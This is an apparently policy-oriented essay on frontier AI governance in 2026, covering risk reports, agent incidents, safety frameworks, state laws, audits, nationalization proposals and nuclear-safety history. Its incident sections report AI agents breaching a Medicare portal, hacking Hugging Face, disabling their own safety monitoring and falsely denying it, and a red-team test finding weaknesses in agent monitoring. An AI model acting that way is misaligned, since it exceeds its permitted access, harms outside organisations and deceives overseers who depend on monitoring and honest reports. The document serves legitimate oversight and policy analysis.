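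*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable of catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

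The risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and Anthropic and its competitors are working to increase them. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. NASA was in a similar position with Starliner, which it knew too little about. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that report would have been too reassured.

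In the report, Anthropic also discloses lapses that a more defensive company would probably have left out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several, including a production run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior and a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Reason would count the disclosure as part of a reporting culture, but the lapses show that some of the company's routines did not work.

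Thresholds have a mixed record. OpenAI said on August 7, 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model because internal tests had found that it crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to the newsletter X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). That threshold led to an expensive pause, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research may have worked less well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

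### OpenAI's incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

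A delay that long could mean that OpenAI knew and kept quiet, or that it took a long time to find out what its own agent had done. Either would be serious, but a reporting deadline would fix only the first problem. Poor detection is plausible, since in July another OpenAI agent, still being tested, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and surprised officials. X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI responded in August by slowing its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

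On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One agent then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company said it had no satisfying explanation.

Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that a three-week outside test in July and August had found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its own agents. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the AI safety group METR had not checked the fixes. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI says it now monitors every evaluation of its most capable models and every run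 of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

Nineteen published incidents may reflect unusually careless work or unusual openness, and a company that has published none may not be looking, so incident counts are a poor basis for ranking companies. Anthropic's handling of its own incidents wasn't exemplary. It wrote to Congress that cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. NASA was similarly slow to call Starliner's crewed flight a mishap.

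### One promise weakened, one practice strengthened

Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy that it would pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed that promise. The company mainly argued that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change again in October as necessary for flexibility, in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

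The argument may well be right about a single company, but every company can make it. Anthropic's previous policy already allowed weaker safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, and Google DeepMind's latest framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If companies measure themselves against each other, one that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to do the same. This resembles normalization of deviance, except that each company compares itself with a competitor's last decision instead of its own.

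Anthropic explained the changes to its framework, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes xAI made to its own in August 2025. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in many places.

A company can also slow development without having promised to. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents. Public alarm was high by then, so these decisions don't show what either company would do about a danger known only to its own staff.

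Outside evaluation at Anthropic has become stronger. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

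Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. It is roughly the reverse of delegated certification at Boeing. Anthropic also gave up its right to veto what METR publishes. It can still demand redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified. A year earlier, none of the 12 frameworks included a similar commitment.

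Three weeks after the announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and withholding the evidence may even be good for safety, but the public has to trust METR's judgment without seeing much of what it was based on. Anthropic could also dismiss its examiners, which a bank cannot do.

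### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require some of these practices. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law will require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state had done, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

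Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice. The code is the only one of these measures that deals with culture directly. It calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture and lists signs of one, such as leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. The IAEA's advisers took much the same approach in 1991.

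| Practice | Where the law requires it | What a company can still drop |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | California; New York and Illinois from 2027; the EU | Most of the specific promises in it |
| Incident reports | California; New York from 2027; the EU | Reports of incidents too minor for the legal definition |
| Whistleblower protection | California; the EU | Promises that go further than the law |
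| Independent audit | Illinois from 2028 | Evaluators with employee-like access |
| Healthy risk culture | The EU code, for companies that sign it | Any cultural commitment outside the code |
| Stopping when the risk is too high | The EU code, by the company's own standard of acceptable risk | A promise to pause alone |

California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because the company writes the framework, it has a reason to promise less. Anthropic has published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its fuller safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints Mowshowitz summarizes, says the compliance document has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended the document as needed for flexibility. A company that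 changes its framework must publish its reasons, so a silent revision like xAI's should now be harder in California.

Incident rules have a similar gap. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and signs of a greater risk of catastrophe, so the breach of the Australian portal might not have counted as one.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In 2026 Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

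### Proposals for independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), the most detailed plan for outside checking, proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify companies' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole organization, including the models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. They would monitor fast-changing systems continuously and periodically review governance and safety culture in more depth.

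The auditing plan from Brundage and colleagues has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

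They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, and rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Governments could require audits when they buy AI, and could press companies to carry insurance for the risks. Audits would also help insurers see how careful a firm is, as Shavell's model requires them to. Several of the many contributors work for organizations, including METR, that could sell or carry out such audits, so they stand to gain if the proposal is adopted.

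Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can check a company's profits because profit has an agreed definition, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. For example, Anthropic claims in its August report that serious hidden misalignment from the training process is "somewhat unlikely", and it is hard to say what audit finding would prove that wrong. Auditors could still check simpler things, such as whether the company's monitoring was switched on.

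*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026) argues from disasters such as Challenger that safety depends on a whole system of people, incentives and technology, so a company can't install it like a tool. The paper describes audits and documentation that focus on the model as rituals nobody has shown to work. It recommends giving safety staff senior positions and rewarding "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault, and it warns against working in a constant rush.

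Kroll and colleagues dismiss worries about hypothetical future AI as a distraction, which looks less convincing after a summer in which agents hacked outside organizations. Their main point holds up better, because those agents ran inside companies that had decided what they could access and how closely to watch them. That point also conflicts less with the audit plan than it seems to, since Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and study decisions, and share the fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Inspectors can visit in person and still miss the problem, as happened at the Army battalion involved in the collision near Washington.

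## Proposals for state-led frontier AI and the historical analogies behind them

Independent audits would leave frontier AI in private hands, but other proposals would give the state a much larger role, from owning shares in the companies to building the models itself. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to the Slashdot post *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

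### Who could stop a dangerous model

A company trains a frontier model, which can take months, and then releases it to customers. The main forms of state leadership differ in who could stop the training or the release.

| Form | Who could stop a run or release | Who outside could force a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Managers who answer to the government | Courts, and any regulator willing to act against the government |
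| One government project with contractors | The project's director or the president | Congress, if it knows enough |
| Multinational laboratory | The laboratory's director | Member states, under the treaty's voting rules |
| Defense procurement | The company | Nobody; the department can only refuse to buy |
| Private development under strict licensing | The company | The regulator |

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the companies would pay in shares to a public fund, according to Fortune (2026). The fund could stop a model release only if its shares carried enough votes. It would also gain when the companies grew, so the government would have a financial reason to let them keep growing.

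Proposals for a single government AI project usually take the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as their model. The Army ran it, and companies such as DuPont built and operated the plants. The contractors' engineers could object to a decision but not block it.

*An international project to develop AGI*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, includes a plain-English draft treaty for a multinational AI laboratory. The laboratory's voting rules would matter a great deal. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, each member state has one vote and a simple majority settles most questions, but governments would probably want a veto over something as important as AI. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control the most dangerous nuclear activities, under which no country could veto the punishment of violators,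 and the Soviet Union refused.

Of the five, only licensing would clearly give two separate bodies the power to stop a model. The state AI laws require companies to publish plans and report incidents, but not to ask for permission.

### What governments had done by December 2026

The US government has become far more involved in the AI industry since late 2025, though it has not taken over an AI company. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department has called AI "the next Manhattan Project" in a post that Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes.

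Genesis is much less than that. Its first year produced 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The October round included 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026), or about $13 million each. Nvidia has committed computing resources and expertise (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). The program mostly helps scientists use AI, and it gives the Department of Energy no power over what OpenAI or Google releases.

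The Defense Department and Anthropic disputed who sets the limits on a model that the government has bought. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a court opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and it refused on February 26. In March the department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

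Two courts have since reached different results, on separate legal grounds. In August a California judge ruled that a parallel designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision two to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to one (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

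The department has a serious argument that a commander can't rely on a tool its maker might change or disable, and that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Platformer replies that the law puts so few limits on AI that "any lawful use" would allow the Pentagon to build the systems Anthropic fears. Unusually, the government customer in this case wanted fewer restrictions than the seller, whereas NASA used its contracts to demand more safety than SpaceX or Boeing had to provide for private customers.

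The government has also shown that it can halt access to a model quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which blocked foreign users, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes that the concern was a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Outsiders have no evidence to judge whether officials were right to act.

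Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release frontier models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access, according to TechTarget.

Britain is seeking an international agreement instead of a state laboratory. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Developers would have to keep their systems under human control, disclose risks and incidents, and let independent experts check how they manage the risks. The compact would also commit countries to keeping AI beneficial and away from bad actors. No other country has signed up yet, and the proposal does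 not specify who could stop a developer that failed a check.

### For and against nationalization

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a few rich owners should not control a technology that he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. He starts with a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent, yet continues to work on it. People outside the companies can't tell whether the danger is real or a sales pitch. A bill that Anthropic drafted would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

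In a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty. He wants the public to take the companies without paying for them, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defense orders first. That law would probably not be enough, because its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953 and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

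Ackerman is right that companies with a stake in the outcome should not decide alone how much risk everyone else must bear. But the case for public ownership also depends on the government being more careful than the companies, and he worries about AI companies embedding themselves in the "Security State". Nationalization through a defense law would give the companies' models to the part of the government that wanted fewer limits on Claude.

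In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthor Nathan Sanders (2026) make a more limited proposal, to nationalize the two companies if investors abandon them. They point out that the founders of both companies distrusted profit-seeking AI developers, and argue that market incentives changed the companies anyway. Hart and colleagues' model partly supports this worry, but in that model public ownership helps only if the government cares about the harm.

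Adam Thierer opposes both outright state ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and "soft" versions such as government shareholdings. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try many ideas and customers reject most of them. He argues that a government that owned AI companies would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and could use that power against speech and political freedom. Thierer thinks broad taxes and generally applicable regulation could deal with the real problems with fewer drawbacks.

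Thierer's argument about freedom is stronger than his argument about discovery. A government that owned the leading AI models would control a tool that millions of people use to write and find information, and it could favor its friends without passing a law. The argument about discovery works less well for safety, because competition shows what customers will pay for, and in the 1980s very few would pay for proof that a computer was secure. But Thierer accepts regulation that applies to everyone, so his position is compatible with requiring safety practices by law.

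### One project or several

The best safety argument for centralization is that a single project has no domestic competitor to race. AI companies already justify weaker commitments by pointing to their rivals, and nobody in the industry can slow all of them at once. A single project could also have government-grade security and one person accountable for the decision to continue.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines these claims in more detail than most of the debate. Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing between Western companies, but not necessarily with China, which might centralize in response. The project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought worries most about concentrated power. Without a rival project, fewer outsiders would have the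 expertise to notice wrongdoing, and the rest of the world would probably get worse access to AI. A small group might even use the technology to seize control of the government.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralization is "probably net bad", though it stresses how uncertain this is. It thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

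A calculation with invented numbers shows why an outside check matters so much. Suppose every developer has a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding it back. Suppose also that a regulator, where there is one, catches 80 percent of the models that developers wrongly try to release.

| Arrangement | Chance that no dangerous model gets out |
|---|---|
| Five companies, no regulator | 0.9⁵ = 59% |
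| One project, no regulator | 90% |
| Five companies with a regulator | (1 − 0.1 × 0.2)⁵ = 90% |
| One project with a regulator | 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98% |

Merging five companies into one government project helps about as much as giving them a competent regulator. Doing both is best, but a government project may well lose its regulator, because an agency has little power over a program the president wants. Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators already penalize public bodies less often than private ones. If a political deadline cut the project's own chance of holding back to 80 percent, a project without a regulator would be worse than five companies with one.

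Companies that see the same evidence will often make the same decision, which makes the five-company figures too pessimistic. Racing has the opposite effect, because it makes each company less likely to hold back.

Political deadlines are a danger in state-led projects. In 1934 President Roosevelt gave the Army ten days to take over the air mail. The leaders of a project meant to beat China would find it hard to announce a six-month pause, even if they were far ahead.

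### How safe the nuclear weapons program was

The American nuclear weapons program is a good test of these claims, because for decades the government owned the plants, set the safety rules and inspected itself.

The United States had only one atomic bomb project, the Manhattan Project, but that project still raced. Scientists joined it because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued at full speed. As far as historians know, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left for that reason. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition urging restraint in using the bomb on Japan, but it never reached President Truman. An essay in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed such dissent.

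Secrecy did not keep out spies either. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* points out that the Soviet Union had at least three spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. A modern AI project would have better defenses but also more capable attackers.

#### The criticality deaths

A criticality accident happens when enough plutonium or uranium comes together to start an uncontrolled chain reaction. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos, alone at night and against the rules. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium, and one that he dropped on top set off a burst of radiation. He died 25 days later.

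Nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin lowered a beryllium shell over the same ball of plutonium, using a screwdriver instead of the approved spacers to keep it from closing completely. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. He had done the procedure many times before, so this looks a lot like normalization of deviance. He and his colleagues were among the best-informed people in the world on the hazard, but Daghlian's death had not changed how they worked. Los Alamos then had staff run such experiments by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away.

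A third worker, Cecil Kelley, died in 1958 after switching on the stirrer in a tank that held far more plutonium than anyone expected. Private operation did not prevent such accidents, and Robert Peabody died in a similar one at a company's uranium plant in Rhode Island in 1964. Los Alamos has had no fatal criticality accident since Kelley's, but its safety habits needed upkeep. In 2011 technicians there put eight plutonium rods close together to take a photograph. Many of the laboratory's criticality experts left around that time, and in 2013 its director halted work at the plutonium plant because of weaknesses in criticality safety.

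#### A promoter that regulated itself

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the weapons program in 1947. In 1954 Congress also asked it to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety, two jobs that conflicted. At hearings in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories expressed doubts about the emergency reactor cooling systems that its leaders had accepted. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and an independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in January 1975.

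But that reform covered only civilian reactors. The weapons plants passed to the agency that became the Department of Energy, which kept checking its own work for more than a decade. Contractors operated the plants without public scrutiny, and because the government repaid their costs and protected them from most liability, they also lacked the financial reason to be careful that Shavell describes.

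In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine to help the Air Force test ways of detecting Soviet plants. The release was roughly 8,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity), while the accident at Three Mile Island released fewer than 30 curies of radioactive iodine. People living near Hanford found out about the 1949 release in 1986. At Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver, a fire in 1969 led Edward Martell, an outside scientist, to test the soil beyond the fence. He found plutonium, much of it from leaking waste drums.

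Outsiders forced most of the later changes at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants. In 1984 a federal court rejected the department's claim that its Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee was exempt from hazardous waste law. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can investigate and publish recommendations but can't close a plant. FBI agents raided Rocky Flats in 1989, and its contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The department now expects the remaining cleanup of its sites to cost more than $500 billion.

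Some of this damage came from the waste practices of the time, which were poor in private industry too. Secrecy made it worse, because neighbors, state officials and independent scientists could not question practices they didn't know about.

#### Making the weapons themselves safer

The same program did excellent work on preventing accidental nuclear explosions. In 1968 the Defense Department required that a new weapon's chance of a nuclear explosion be below one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire, and below one in a billion over the weapon's life in normal conditions.

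Engineers at Sandia, a national laboratory that AT&T ran without profit, met the safety requirements for nuclear weapons by putting the parts that fire the weapon behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Switches called strong links let power through only after they receive unusual signals that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. The barrier also encloses weak links, which fail at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire disables the weapon before the strong links fail.

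The Defense Department has listed 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear explosion. Luck played some part. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and a single switch may have kept one of its bombs from exploding.

Weapons with the new system entered service in 1977, but the military was slow to replace or modify older ones. Some missiles without it stayed on bombers ready for takeoff until 1990. A state program can invent a very good safety practice and still take more than a decade to use it everywhere.

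### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) examines how the nuclear analogy has spread through AI policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and the energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Gibbons thinks the analogy is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a president's order would cause the harm directly, whereas a released model does harm later, when someone misuses it. Gibbons still wants the government involved, with the time and space to deal with the dangers.

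The difference between launching a weapon and releasing a model also affects safety practice. A nuclear weapon has one legitimate user and is kept under guard, so its designers can list the conditions in which it must not explode, whereas a frontier model has many millions of users who ask it to do things its developers never considered. Safety engineers cannot separate out the model's dangerous capabilities, because the ability to find flaws in software is useful both for repairing it and for attacking it.

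The hazard from AI is also much less understood than the nuclear one. Slotin's colleagues could calculate how close the plutonium was to a chain reaction, and Sandia's engineers could burn or crush a component to see what it did. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model always does what its developers want (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A one-in-a-million limit would mean little for an AI model because nobody could show that it had been met.

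In the 1940s, the government could recruit the leading physicists and own the only plants that made bomb material. Now the best AI researchers and most of the computing power are in private companies, as Nvidia's part in Genesis shows. A state project would therefore begin by hiring those researchers or contracting with those firms. If it relied on contractors without having experts of its own, it could accept the risk of a system it did not understand well enough, as NASA did with Starliner.

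The pace is also different. The military took those older missiles off alert 13 years after the first weapon with Sandia's system. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a safety review can be out of date when it appears. Central planning might slow this down, which would help safety, but an agency that moved at the military's pace would face heavy pressure to hurry if foreign developers moved faster.

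The pressure to win can also weaken older safety rules. Guerra and Khlaaf examine initiatives to build nuclear plants faster to power AI, including policies that would lower long-established nuclear safety standards. Borrowing the nuclear industry's safety methods for AI while relaxing them at the plants that power it would be inconsistent.

### What government testers can do now

Every form of state leadership needs officials who can tell whether a model is dangerous. In the United States, most of them work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary and says the tests focus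 on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

Such tests show what a model could help someone do. They reveal less about how carefully the company watches its own agents, and inadequate monitoring was a large part of the trouble in the summer of 2026.

CAISI is small for its job. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI's assigned tasks would cost up to $84 million, including $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. IFP also judged that the government was "largely unprepared" for the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, despite more than a year of warnings. CAISI has some support in Congress. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised its experts' research in his June *CAISI Letter* (2026) and argued that the ability to understand frontier AI would become more important.

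Other agencies with roles in the June order have lost staff. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, reports that the Trump administration cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The National Security Agency mostly avoided cuts but lost leaders in what the center calls a political purge. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* reports that the NSA's role under the order is classified. Secrecy may be necessary for testing cyberweapons, but it would make the testers' mistakes harder to find.

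The British Prime Minister's Office announced another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much would go to testing. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. The institute warned in its November letter that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. It plans to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
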